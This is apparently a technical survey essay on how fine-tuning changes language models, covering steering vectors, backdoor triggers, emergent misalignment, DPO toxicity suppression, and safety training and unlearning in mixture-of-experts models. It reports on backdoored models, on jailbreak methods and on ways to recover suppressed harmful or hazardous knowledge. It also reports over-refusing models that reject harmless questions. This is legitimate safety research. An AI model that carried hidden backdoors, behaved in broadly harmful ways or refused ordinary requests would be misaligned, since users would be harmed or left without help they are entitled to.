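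*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for other models and tasks. Its scores measure how often a fine-tuned model correctly described its own new behaviour. A 32-billion-parameter coding model scored 85 per cent with a rank-1 adapter trained on insecure code in a single layer, 76 per cent with a vector extracted from that adapter, and 87 per cent with a directly trained vector. In a word game, the extracted vectors scored 64 and 53 per cent, compared with 66 and 56 per cent for the adapters.

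The training method seems to matter a great deal. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) instructed a "teacher" model to have a preference, such as loving cats, and had it write lists of numbers. A "student" copy fine-tuned on those numbers came to share the preference. The instruction had shifted the teacher's residual stream in a nearly constant direction, and the student learned a similar shift. Resetting the student's component along its learned direction to its value before fine-tuning removed more than half of the new preference. However, the student acquired the preference only when it was trained with LoRA. When all the weights could change, it learned the teacher's shift more weakly and less consistently. Plain gradient descent also failed to transfer the preference, because a few LoRA parameters with very large gradients dominated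 the updates, whereas Adam let the small but persistent push towards the shift accumulate.

A constant vector cannot reproduce every change to the weights. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trained additions to the residual stream that made up 0.04 per cent of the parameters, and came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. But those additions depended on the input, so the result does not show that a constant would have been enough.

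### How a constant can act only when a trigger appears

In the backdoor task, Wang and colleagues trained the model to choose the risky option if a trigger phrase appeared and the safe option otherwise. Adding a single vector at the last token, whether or not the trigger was present, made the model do this almost perfectly on new examples. This is surprising because the vector contains no information about the prompt.

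Attention can supply the missing condition. Adding a vector $s$ to the last token changes its query by $W_Q s$, where $W_Q$ is the matrix that produces queries. The score for an earlier token $j$ with key $k_j$ then rises by

$$\Delta_j = \frac{(W_Q s) \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The change to the query is always the same, but its effect depends on which keys are present. Suppose a head attends equally to 50 tokens, one of which is the trigger. If the new query raises the trigger's score by 6 and leaves the others alone, the trigger's attention weight goes from 2 per cent to $e^6/(e^6+49)$, or about 89 per cent. The head now passes on the trigger's value vector, which may push the model towards risk. If the trigger is absent, no score rises and the head behaves as before.

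To check this explanation, the researchers replaced the last token's queries in the steered model with those of the original model. With the original queries in every layer, the trigger stopped working. They call this evidence preliminary, and it does not identify which attention heads are involved.

Unlike the other vectors, this one did not generalise. When asked about its behaviour, the steered model could not report that it had a backdoor, and it scored worse than the original model. LoRA failed in the same way, so the failure is little evidence about the limits of constants. But it does show that a model can succeed on held-out examples of the training task even when it has learned in a very limited way.

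### Why narrow training can produce broad misbehaviour

*Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour caused by training on narrowly harmful data. Betley and colleagues discovered it after fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. Very small changes are enough to cause it. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced it using rank-1 adapters in just nine layers of a 14-billion-parameter model.

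A model could fit a dataset of bad medical advice perfectly by giving bad advice about medicine and behaving well otherwise. Training does not find this narrow solution, partly because the data cover only medicine, so the loss cannot penalise bad behaviour on other topics.

Gradient descent also makes the broad solution easy to reach, as a simplified calculation shows. A rank-1 adapter adds the vector $b\,(a \cdot x)$, where $b$ sets the direction and $a \cdot x$ acts as a gate. If every training example pushes the output the same way, $a$ moves along the average training input. Suppose that the training examples are all medical, that all text shares a component of length 3, and that medical text adds a component of length 1 at right angles to it. The gate's value is then proportional to 9 + 1 = 10 on medical text and 9 on other text, so the new behaviour is 90 per cent as strong on unrelated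 topics. Confining it to medicine would require removing the shared component from $a$, which training on medical examples alone does not encourage.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for alternatives by varying the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning task. No strong run behaved better on broad questions at a similar or lower training loss. There could still be narrow solutions that none of these schedules reached.

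If the gate picture is right, misbehaviour should be weaker on prompts that are less like the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found this pattern in 12 combinations of model and dataset. They measured how far 822 chat prompts lay from the centre of the training data in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, the rank correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the answers averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before. Averaging the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reporting the best layer both make the correlation look stronger, although the correlation appeared in many layers. Rewriting the content of the data in another format, such as turning medical advice into computer code, roughly halved the misbehaviour on average.

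### A persona that exists before the harmful training

The broad solution may be easy to learn because the model already represents something like a reckless speaker. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, July 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful training, the model processed each answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the answer's wording was identical both times, the difference in activations reflected how the speaker had been described.

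Four directions summarised these differences in each of four domains, including sports advice and code. Each domain's four directions define a *subspace*, the set of all vectors that combinations of them can produce. Subspaces from different domains overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones score 0.0008.

Nadaf then intervened on the shared subspace:

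- Fine-tuning on harmful data made 27.7 per cent of answers misaligned. Removing the subspace from the residual stream throughout training brought this to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5 per cent.
- Adding the subspace to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of answers misaligned while they remained coherent. A random vector of the same length had no such effect.
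- Removing the subspace only after training eliminated about 36 per cent of the misalignment.
- Preventing two kinds of weight matrix from updating along the subspace made no difference (26.6 per cent, against 26.7 without the restriction).

The second result is good evidence that a model can become broadly misaligned through directions it already has. The first is harder to interpret, because removing the subspace also abolished the narrow behaviour. The share of answers that followed the harmful training fell from 90 per cent to zero. The intervention therefore did not steer training towards a narrow solution. It stopped the model from learning the task at all, perhaps because giving reckless medical advice is itself part of acting as a reckless speaker. (Preventative steering, which a later section covers, *adds* an unwanted direction during training and takes it away afterwards.)

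Removal after training had only a partial effect, either because the misbehaviour had acquired other routes or because the removal was imprecise. Editing the weights of trained models worked no better. In one test, Nadaf cleared the persona directions from the matrices that write to the residual stream, then extracted the directions again from the edited model. About 97 per cent of what this recovered lay inside the subspace the edit was meant to clear.

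Li and colleagues dispute that a general persona explains the effect. They compared the directions that separate misaligned from ordinary answers in models trained on different data. The cosine similarity between the directions for medical and financial advice was 0.77, consistent with the convergence Soligo and colleagues reported, but between those for medical advice and insecure code it was −0.04. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction cut the misalignment rate from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing the code-trained model's direction raised it to 15.3 per cent.

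That last result is strong evidence against a single misalignment direction shared by all such models. It is weaker evidence against a shared subspace, because different datasets could use different directions within it. Nadaf's published harmful models were all trained on advice, the type of data for which Li and colleagues also found the most agreement. The evidence that training on code uses the same persona is much weaker. In Nadaf's own runs on insecure code, at most 5.2 per cent of answers were misaligned, no more than in the control runs on educational code.

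Li and colleagues also instructed models to act as an evil persona and found no consistent link between misbehaviour and distance from the training data, with correlations ranging from −0.66 to 0.69 across four models. But an instructed persona that appears everywhere could still share directions with a fine-tuned persona that appears mainly near the training data.

All these rates should be treated with caution. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure emergent misalignment almost at once, but traced most of the effect to a difference in the length of the training responses. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that re-scoring identical answers with another judge or threshold can substantially change the measured rate. It also says the reason for such broad generalisation is still an open question.

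### The dispute over preference training and toxicity

Evidence from safety training itself comes from *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common method that learns from pairs of answers. For a preferred answer $y_+$ and a rejected answer $y_-$, the loss is

$$C = -\log\,\text{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-)}\right]\right)$$

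where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss discourages moving away from the original. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, by whatever internal route.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium less toxic. They wrote the output of a feed-forward block as a sum over its neurons:

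$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \phi(k_i \cdot x)$$

Neuron $i$ adds the fixed vector $v_i$ in proportion to its activation $m_i$, which depends on how well the input matches $k_i$. Some of these vectors promote insults and swear words. DPO cut the average toxicity score on provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic vectors hardly changed. The neurons that add them were less active because an offset from earlier layers had moved the residual stream away from the inputs that activate them.

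This offset came from small changes to many neurons' output vectors, not from one bias parameter. The changes add up because most neurons in GPT-2 have a slightly negative activation when they are "off". If 4,096 neurons have an activation of −0.1 and training moves each output vector by −0.001 along some direction, the block adds about 0.41 along that direction at every token. This acts as an implicit bias, even though no individual weight has changed much.

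When Lee and colleagues made a few of the toxic neurons easier to activate, toxicity returned to its original level. They concluded that DPO bypasses the toxic neurons and leaves the model's ability to produce toxic text intact.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) agree in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that the ability survives, but they found that the toxic neurons account for little of the reduction in toxicity. (Andrew Lee is an author of both papers.) They set the activations of selected neurons in the original model to the averages measured after DPO. The table gives toxicity scores for three versions of each model and the share of DPO's reduction that the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced.

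| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

The rest of the reduction was spread across the feed-forward blocks. After DPO, slightly more than half of all neurons pushed less towards toxicity, and the others pushed more. Some of the helpful changes weakened neurons that promote toxic words, and others strengthened neurons that oppose them. Patching all the neurons that had changed helpfully brought toxicity to 0.139 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.278 in Llama. Patching these neurons matches or beats DPO in some models, which is not surprising because Yang and colleagues selected only neurons that had moved in the right direction.

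The patches also replaced varying activations with fixed averages, which could lower toxicity by itself. Setting the same neurons to their averages from before DPO would control for this.

The two papers' interventions test different things. Making toxic neurons easier to activate shows that the old ability is still available, but it can push the neurons beyond their original state, so it cannot show how DPO suppressed them. Patching activations from the fine-tuned model into the original model shows how much a group of neurons achieves alone, but it can miss changes that matter only in combination.

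Suppose a model produces an insult whenever its total push towards one exceeds 5. Before training, toxic neurons contribute 4 and all other neurons contribute 4. Training lowers both contributions to 2, and the insults stop. Patching the new toxic neurons into the old model gives 2 + 4 = 6, so the insults remain and the toxic neurons seem to explain none of the improvement. Restoring the old toxic neurons in the new model gives 4 + 2 = 6, so the insults return and the toxic neurons seem to explain all of it. The low percentages in the table therefore rule out quieter toxic neurons being sufficient for most of the improvement. A restoration test would be needed to measure how much of the improvement would remain if those neurons went back to their old activity.

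### When a constant offset is a shortcut

If training is meant to make a model prefer caution in general, a vector that activates the model's existing concept of caution is the intended change. The change carries over to new situations because the rest of the network already uses that concept. The same vector would be a shortcut if the model was meant to learn which risks are worth taking, since a constant push towards safety can satisfy training examples in which the safe option is always right.

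In the toxicity experiments, the offset is legitimate if the aim was a model that seldom insults people in normal use, but it is an architectural shortcut if the aim was a model that cannot easily produce insults, because the toxic vectors remain and a small intervention brings them back into use. Spreading the offset more widely makes it harder to locate and restore, but makes little difference to this judgement.

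Emergent misalignment shows that an offset can also change behaviour outside the intended topic. A model trained to give bad medical advice can satisfy its objective by giving bad advice on every topic, and held-out medical questions would not expose the problem. A better test uses inputs on which the offset should produce the wrong behaviour, such as harmless requests for a model trained to refuse, or other topics for a model trained on a single topic. Including such inputs in the training data makes the loss penalise the offset, which is consistent with the weaker offsets that Minder and colleagues found with mixed data.

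Constants reproduce the least of a training gain when the model has to learn something new, though they can still reproduce much of it. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image and video generators, constant steering vectors recovered 112 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning in one video model. When fine-tuning taught image models to draw six fictional people, the vectors recovered 68 to 83 per cent of the gain in likeness, and a LoRA with the same number of parameters recovered more. The part of a training gain that a constant does not reproduce is therefore a good place to look for new learning.

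## Safety training and unlearning in mixture-of-experts models

Unlike a dense model, an MoE model has routers that safety training could change to send harmful requests to different experts. MoE models also suit the restoration test unusually well, because researchers can record which experts the original model used for a prompt and make the trained model use the same ones.

### Safety gains under the old routing

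Liang and colleagues ran this test on OLMoE, a small open model with 64 experts in each of its 16 layers. They trained all its weights to refuse harmful requests disguised with three published jailbreak methods, which reword a request so that a model no longer refuses it. For each test request, they then made the trained model use the original model's expert choices while it read the prompt. The table gives harmlessness, the share of answers that a judge model rated harmless. RASA is their own training method, explained below.

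| Jailbreak method | Before training | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning, old routing | RASA | RASA, old routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Persuasion | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

With the old routing restored, full fine-tuning kept 27, 49 and 41 per cent of its gain, while RASA kept 89, 96 and 95 per cent. At least half of the gain from full fine-tuning therefore depended on the new routing. The gain that remained cannot come from the routing of the prompt, so full fine-tuning also made some real repairs elsewhere in the model. In Mixtral 8x7B, which has only 8 experts per layer, restoring the old routing after full fine-tuning lowered harmlessness by a similar amount, about 0.4.

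The test could understate the role of routing, because the model went back to choosing its own experts once it began writing the answer. It could also overstate that role if the old routing no longer matches the retrained experts. An equally large random change to the routing would be a useful control.

Another measurement suggests that the shortcut diverted only a small share of traffic away from the experts that Liang and colleagues had identified as critical to safety. On disguised requests, the fully fine-tuned model used these experts 15 to 18 per cent less often than the original model did.

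The fully fine-tuned models also did badly on harmless requests. The OLMoE model trained against DeepInception refused every harmless question in a test of excessive refusal, and it scored about 1 per cent on the GSM8K word problems, down from 62 per cent before training. The other two refused 72 and 74 per cent of the harmless questions, compared with 17 per cent for the original model. When every training example is a refusal, refusing everything is optimal, and these models had come close to doing that. Developers normally include harmless requests in safety training, which penalises refusing everything. The experiment therefore shows that full fine-tuning can rely heavily on routing, but the extent may differ in a model that has learned to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

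### How RASA trains experts and routers separately

RASA starts from pairs of prompts with the same harmful aim, one plain and one disguised. It keeps a pair only if the current model refuses the plain version and complies with the disguised one. For expert $e$ in layer $l$, it then computes

$$\Delta_{l,e} = P(\text{active} \mid \text{disguised}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{plain})$$

If an expert is active on 30 per cent of the disguised prompts and 10 per cent of the plain ones, its score is 0.2. RASA selects the highest-scoring 10 to 15 per cent of the experts in each layer and trains only those experts to refuse the disguised requests. The router stays frozen, so training cannot reduce the loss by changing the router's weights. The refusals vary in wording so that the experts do not just memorise one sentence.

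In the next phase, RASA freezes the experts and trains the router to treat disguised prompts like plain ones. The loss is

$$C_{\text{router}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\bar p^{\,l}_{\text{plain}} \,\|\, \bar p^{\,l}_{\text{disguised}}\big)$$

where $\bar p^{\,l}$ is the average distribution of routing probabilities in layer $l$ and $L$ is the number of layers. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. If a layer with two experts gives them 0.8 and 0.2 on plain prompts but 0.4 and 0.6 on disguised ones, the divergence is 0.33, and it falls to zero when the two distributions match. RASA matches averages over a batch, so individual prompts can still take unusual routes. The two phases alternate for three rounds.

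Changes to the experts account for most of RASA's gain in harmlessness. When Liang and colleagues returned the selected experts to their original weights but kept RASA's new router, harmlessness fell from 1.00 to 0.31. When they instead moved the retrained experts into the original model, harmlessness rose from 0.10 to 0.74. If both tests used the same jailbreak method, as the starting score of 0.10 suggests, the retrained experts alone produce about 71 per cent of the gain and the new router alone about 23 per cent.

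In the control for the first test, returning an equal number of randomly chosen experts to their original weights left harmlessness at 0.92. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because RASA never trained most of the experts in a random set, so restoring them changed nothing. The two tests show that the gain lies mainly in the experts that RASA trained, but not that those experts originally caused the harmful answers.

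Another experiment gives a reason to doubt that they had. When Liang and colleagues applied the same procedure to randomly chosen experts, harmlessness against the jailbreak method used in training was just as high. They interpret this as more evidence of routing shortcuts. But the router was frozen during training, so a simpler explanation is that almost any large enough group of experts can learn to refuse. The choice of experts mattered more for how often the model refused harmless questions. OLMoE refused 34 to 93 per cent of them with random experts, compared with 12 to 24 per cent with the selected ones.

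RASA may also teach early experts to trigger refusals without changing the later experts that produce the harmful text. In OLMoE, 86 to 96 per cent of the experts it trained were in the first four layers, and none were beyond the sixth. These early experts could learn to recognise a disguised request and add a signal that makes later layers produce a refusal, much as DPO reduced toxicity through an offset from earlier layers. Restoring the old routing would not reveal whether this had happened, because it leaves the early experts as RASA trained them.

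RASA nevertheless held up better than full fine-tuning in a stress test that targeted the routing with full access to the model's weights. The test succeeded 85 per cent of the time against the original OLMoE, 60 per cent against the fully fine-tuned version and 12 per cent against the RASA version. Liang and colleagues ran only one test of this kind, on one model.

Training against one jailbreak method only partly protected against others. An OLMoE model trained against FlipAttack scored 1.00 on that method but only 0.18 and 0.20 on the other two. Training on all three raised the scores to between 0.98 and 1.00. In conversations that an automated adversary adapted over several turns, harmlessness was 0.20, and a version of RASA designed for conversations raised it to between 0.45 and 0.55. However, training Qwen3-30B-A3B on all three methods also raised the share of harmless questions it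 refused from 5 to 24 per cent.

### Routing changes when fine-tuning weakens safety

Routing might also explain how later training undoes safety. In *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three safety-trained MoE models, once on ordinary instructions and once on a mixture that included harmful examples. In both cases, the routing of harmful requests moved away from the original model's routing, and the models gave more unsafe answers. These changes were strongly correlated, but both grew with the number of training steps, so the correlation alone is weak evidence that the routing change caused the unsafe answers.

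An intervention provides better evidence. The researchers' method, SafeMoE, adds a penalty for changing the routing of 100 harmful instructions:

$$C_{\text{penalty}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{original}} \,\|\, p_{\text{current}}\big)$$

After fine-tuning on the mixture, OLMoE gave unsafe answers to 62 per cent of harmful test requests without the penalty and 5 per cent with it. The penalty hardly changed its score on the task it was learning, summarising dialogues (48.9 instead of 49.3). In a harsher test on larger models, the penalty reduced unsafe answers from 84 to 7 per cent in gpt-oss-20b, from 79 to 3 per cent in Llama 4 Scout and from 78 to 8 per cent in Mixtral 8x22B (141 billion parameters).

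Kim and colleagues attribute this to the preserved routing, but the penalty probably preserves more than that. A router computes its scores from the residual stream, so keeping the scores constant also limits how far earlier layers can change the vectors for harmful requests. Attention and the experts also use those vectors. Restoring the old routing in a model fine-tuned without the penalty would show how much of the harm comes from the change in routing alone.

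Keeping the routing of harmful requests constant can protect existing refusals, but it doesn't create many new ones. When Liang and colleagues tested SafeMoE against their three jailbreak methods, OLMoE's harmlessness rose only from 0.47 to 0.53, from 0.10 to 0.18 and from 0.24 to 0.30. Zhang and Li (2026) find in *RASET* that routing in safety-trained MoE models mostly follows the topic of a request, and that safety behaviour can change with little change in routing, so a safety gain can depend on routing but doesn't have to.

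### Why freezing the router is not enough

In unlearning, the model may stop using the experts that hold unwanted knowledge while the knowledge stays in their weights. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) were the first to describe this problem, in *SEUF*. They tested unlearning by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on text about the unwanted subject, and varied which weights could change. Unlearning should lower accuracy on hazardous questions from the WMDP benchmark without lowering it on general knowledge questions. The table gives accuracy on both. Each question has four choices, so guessing gives 0.25.

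| Model | Weights that trained | Hazardous questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | None | 0.419 | 0.598 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Routers and experts | 0.295 | 0.339 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Routers only | 0.253 | 0.298 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Experts only | 0.254 | 0.324 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | None | 0.380 | 0.550 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Routers and experts | 0.246 | 0.315 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Routers only | 0.238 | 0.332 |
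| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Experts only | 0.260 | 0.344 |

Training only the routers lowered the score on hazardous questions to chance, although every expert kept its original weights. A model can therefore get a good forgetting score without anything being erased from its experts. But the general score also fell nearly to chance, and in Qwen1.5-MoE it kept only about 14 per cent of its original margin over guessing. The training had damaged the model as a whole rather than diverting only the hazardous questions.

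The obvious remedy is to freeze the routers and train only the experts. Yet when Zhuang and colleagues tracked which experts processed the unwanted text during unlearning, the selection drifted away from the original even with frozen routers. A router's scores are $s = W_r x$. If training changes an earlier layer so that the router receives $x + \delta$, the scores become

$$s' = W_r x + W_r \delta$$

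For example, suppose expert A's score is the first coordinate of $x$ and expert B's score is the second. With $x = (1.0,\, 0.9)$, the router picks A. If an earlier expert changes $x$ to $(0.9,\, 1.0)$, the same router picks B.

*GRIP* measured how large this effect is in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its measure, *routing stability*, is the number of experts selected both before and after unlearning, divided by the number selected at either time:

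$$\text{RS} = \frac{|S_{\text{before}} \cap S_{\text{after}}|}{|S_{\text{before}} \cup S_{\text{after}}|}$$

A stability of 1 means that the selection of experts is the same as before unlearning. On text that the model was supposed to retain, unlearning with all weights free gave a stability of 0.43, meaning that each layer kept about 4.8 of the 8 experts it uses for each token. With frozen routers, the stability was 0.57, or about 5.8 experts, so freezing them prevented less than half of the change in expert selection. It also did not improve accuracy on general knowledge, which was 0.32 with frozen routers and 0.35 without.

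### Concentrating unlearning on one expert

Zhuang and colleagues proposed to restrict unlearning to a single expert. Their method, also called SEUF, finds the expert to which the router gives the highest average weight on the unwanted text. It then trains only that expert and its part of the router, which together make up 0.06 per cent of the parameters. An extra loss keeps the expert in use:

$$C_{\text{anchor}} = \sum_i (g_i - a_i)^2$$

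where $g_i$ is the router's weight for expert $i$, and $a_i$ is 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the others. Diverting text away from the chosen expert now raises the loss.

The unlearning method RMU pushes a model's internal vectors for unwanted text towards a fixed random vector and keeps the vectors for other text close to their original values. Adding SEUF to RMU raised general accuracy in Qwen1.5-MoE from 0.356 to 0.535, while accuracy on hazardous questions stayed near chance (0.261 without SEUF and 0.254 with it).

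The results do not consistently support the idea that the chosen expert holds the knowledge. In Qwen1.5-MoE, applying RMU to a random expert left hazardous accuracy at 0.351, so the choice of expert seemed to matter. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, hazardous accuracy was 0.272 with the random expert and 0.286 with the chosen one, so unlearning worked slightly better on the random expert.

*From Facts to Personas* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to assume that a frequently used expert stores a particular piece of knowledge. The study added three small LoRA experts per layer to dense models and trained them to imitate 15 characters. Forcing the model to use any single expert hardly changed how closely its answers matched the reference answers, so the experts had learned much the same things. Unlearning two of the characters also changed which experts were selected for the other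 13. These small experts share one frozen dense model, so they may overlap more than the full-sized experts in a pretrained MoE.

### How GRIP constrains the router

GRIP allows all the experts to change and limits only the router. It aims to keep the expert selection the same on retained data, the text whose knowledge the model should keep. Suppose that training proposes to add a vector $u$ to the router weights that compute expert $j$'s score. GRIP requires

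$$u \cdot x = 0 \quad \text{if retained input } x \text{ used expert } j, \qquad u \cdot x \leq m_j(x) \quad \text{otherwise}$$

The margin $m_j(x)$ is how much expert $j$'s score could rise before the expert is selected. The scores of selected experts cannot change, and the other scores can change only if the selection stays the same.

GRIP meets the first condition by removing the part of $u$ that lies along retained inputs. The remaining update lies in their *null space*, the set of directions at right angles to all of them. If the only retained input that used the expert is $(1, 0)$ and training would otherwise apply $u = (-0.3,\, -0.4)$, GRIP changes the update to $(0,\, -0.4)$, so the expert's score for the retained input stays the same.

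A second version of GRIP runs ordinary unlearning first and corrects the router once at the end. The correction uses router weights $W'$ chosen to give the changed vectors $\tilde x$ of retained text their old scores, so that $W'\tilde x \approx W_r x$. This compensates for the drift that a frozen router cannot correct. Training takes 1.21 times as long as ordinary unlearning, compared with 1.71 times for the first version.

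Across four unlearning methods, routing stability on WMDP rose from between 0.21 and 0.45 to at least 0.94. At 0.21, a layer keeps fewer than 3 of its 8 experts for a typical retained input, and at 0.94 it keeps nearly all of them. With RMU, accuracy on general knowledge rose from 0.35 to 0.65, close to the original model's roughly 0.70, while accuracy on hazardous questions stayed near chance. *GRIP* compares the methods at similar levels of forgetting, so less forgetting does not explain the gain in retained knowledge.

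It is less clear why the first version was so stable. A frozen router also satisfies both of GRIP's conditions, because an update of zero leaves every score unchanged, yet its stability was only 0.57, compared with 0.96 for GRIP. The difference must therefore come from the nonzero router updates that GRIP permits. These updates may have counteracted some of the drift, but the conditions do not require them to.

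### Routing of the text to forget

GRIP measures stability on retained data, but a shortcut in unlearning would involve the text the model is supposed to forget. In the example above, suppose a hazardous input is $(0.6,\, 0.8)$. GRIP's corrected update lowers the expert's score for this input by 0.32, which could be enough to deselect the expert while the retained input still shows perfect stability.

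The researchers argue that constraining the routing of retained data also restricts the routing of hazardous text, because the router uses the same weights for both. The size of this effect depends on how similar the two kinds of input are. When they constrained the routing of hazardous text as well, accuracy on hazardous questions was 0.31 instead of 0.24, so the model forgot less. The researchers attribute this to too many constraints, but it would also be expected if some of GRIP's forgetting came from rerouting hazardous text. However, accuracy was 0.26 when they constrained only the routing of hazardous text, which counts against the rerouting explanation. Reporting routing stability on hazardous text for every variant would test this more directly.

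*GRIP* also cites the fact that router gradients are larger than expert gradients as evidence for its account of the shortcut. But its experiments used AdamW, and the earlier router-and-expert calculation showed that raw gradients are weak evidence under optimisers of this kind. The model's many other weights may also absorb the router's influence, as they did with the gates in Aquino-Michaels's experiments.

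### Recovery with and without the old routing

GRIP's main intervention makes the unlearned model use the original expert selection while it answers the hazardous questions again. If the experts still hold the knowledge, accuracy should rise. The table compares this with two tests that changed only the wording or format of the prompt, not the router. All the scores are for RMU or come from matching tests, and the last column is the average rise over the two prompt tests.

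| Method | Own routing | Original routing | Rise | Rise with changed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.26 | 0.37 | 11 points | 11.5 points |
| SEUF | 0.25 | 0.33 | 8 points | 8.5 points |
| GRIP | 0.24 | 0.27 | 3 points | 4.5 points |

Restoring the original routing recovered some knowledge, though less under GRIP, and changing the prompts recovered about as much. Any incomplete unlearning could produce this pattern, because there may be several ways to recover knowledge that remains in a model. The changed prompts might also have moved the routing back towards the original, in which case both tests would have worked through the same mechanism. Recording which experts were selected during the prompt tests would distinguish these explanations. Without that record, recovery under the original routing does not prove that routing caused the forgetting.

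Even the largest recovery was modest. If a model knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest from four choices, its accuracy is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

An accuracy of 0.37 corresponds to knowing 16 per cent of the answers, and 0.27 to knowing about 3 per cent. Multiple-choice scores near 0.25 are also weak evidence of how a model would answer open questions. A broken model and a model missing only the targeted knowledge would both score about 0.25, so accuracy on general questions is needed to tell them apart.

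The size of the rise is also uncertain because the subtraction appears to compare different sets of questions. The test with the original routing used only the hazardous questions for which the expert selection had changed, since restoring the old selection would not affect the others, but the scores in the "own routing" column match those for the whole benchmark. The set tested with the original routing may also differ between methods, because a method that changes the selection for fewer questions leaves fewer to test.

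Another experiment with RMU varied the type of router constraint and the number of experts that could change. It showed that achieving stable routing is not the same as achieving deep forgetting.

| Router constraint | Experts that trained | Routing stability | General accuracy | Rise under original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft penalty | One | 0.89 | 0.58 | 8 points |
| Soft penalty | All active | 0.88 | 0.47 | 7 points |
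| GRIP | One | 0.96 | 0.60 | 7 points |
| GRIP | All active | 0.96 | 0.65 | 3 points |

When only one expert could change, replacing the soft penalty with GRIP's constraint reduced recovery of the hazardous knowledge by one point. Letting all active experts change as well produced a larger reduction. Both GRIP variants had a stability of 0.96 on retained data, although one allowed more than twice as much recovery as the other, so stability is a poor guide to whether the hazardous knowledge has gone.

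RMU complicates the claim that GRIP erases knowledge from the experts. RMU's loss depends only on the internal vectors at one chosen layer. Experts in later layers don't affect those vectors, so they get no gradient from the loss and keep any hazardous knowledge they hold, whatever the router constraint. RMU can still make that knowledge hard to reach, because the later experts receive scrambled vectors, but this is more like the offset that suppresses toxic neurons than like deletion. A stricter test of erasure would restore both the old vectors at the chosen layer and the old routing.

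### Retained data that miss the important experts

Unlearning can also damage an MoE model when its router does not change at all. The usual objective combines a loss on the text to forget with a loss on retained text, which is supposed to protect the model's other abilities. In MoE models, that protection reaches an expert only through retained tokens that the router sends to it. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* writes the gradient for expert $j$ as

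$$\nabla_j C = -p^{f}_j\, \bar g^{f}_j + \lambda\, p^{r}_j\, \bar g^{r}_j$$

Here $p^f_j$ and $p^r_j$ are the shares of forget and retained tokens that use the expert, $\bar g^f_j$ and $\bar g^r_j$ are the average gradients from those tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the protection.

Suppose an expert processes 40 per cent of the tokens to forget but only 2 per cent of the retained tokens. If the average gradient per token is equally large for both sets and the retention weight $\lambda$ is 1, the expert's total forgetting gradient is 20 times as large as its retention gradient. Raising $\lambda$ to 20 would balance the two for this expert, but it would also limit forgetting in experts that already process plenty of retained text.

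The paper's method, TRACE, deals with this in two steps. It first uses a standard outlier rule to select the experts that the text to forget activates unusually often, and trains only those. It then gives more weight to retained tokens that use the selected experts, so that the weighted share of retained tokens comes closer to the share of forget tokens. No retained token gets less weight than before. In one run, the reweighting added about 5 per cent to the training time.

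The table compares ordinary unlearning with the first step alone and with the complete method. Hazardous accuracy is the average accuracy on biology and cybersecurity questions.

| Model | Method | Hazardous accuracy | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Before unlearning | 0.539 | 0.595 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Ordinary unlearning | 0.256 | 0.230 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Selected experts only | 0.266 | 0.573 |
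| Qwen1.5-MoE | TRACE | 0.271 | 0.582 |
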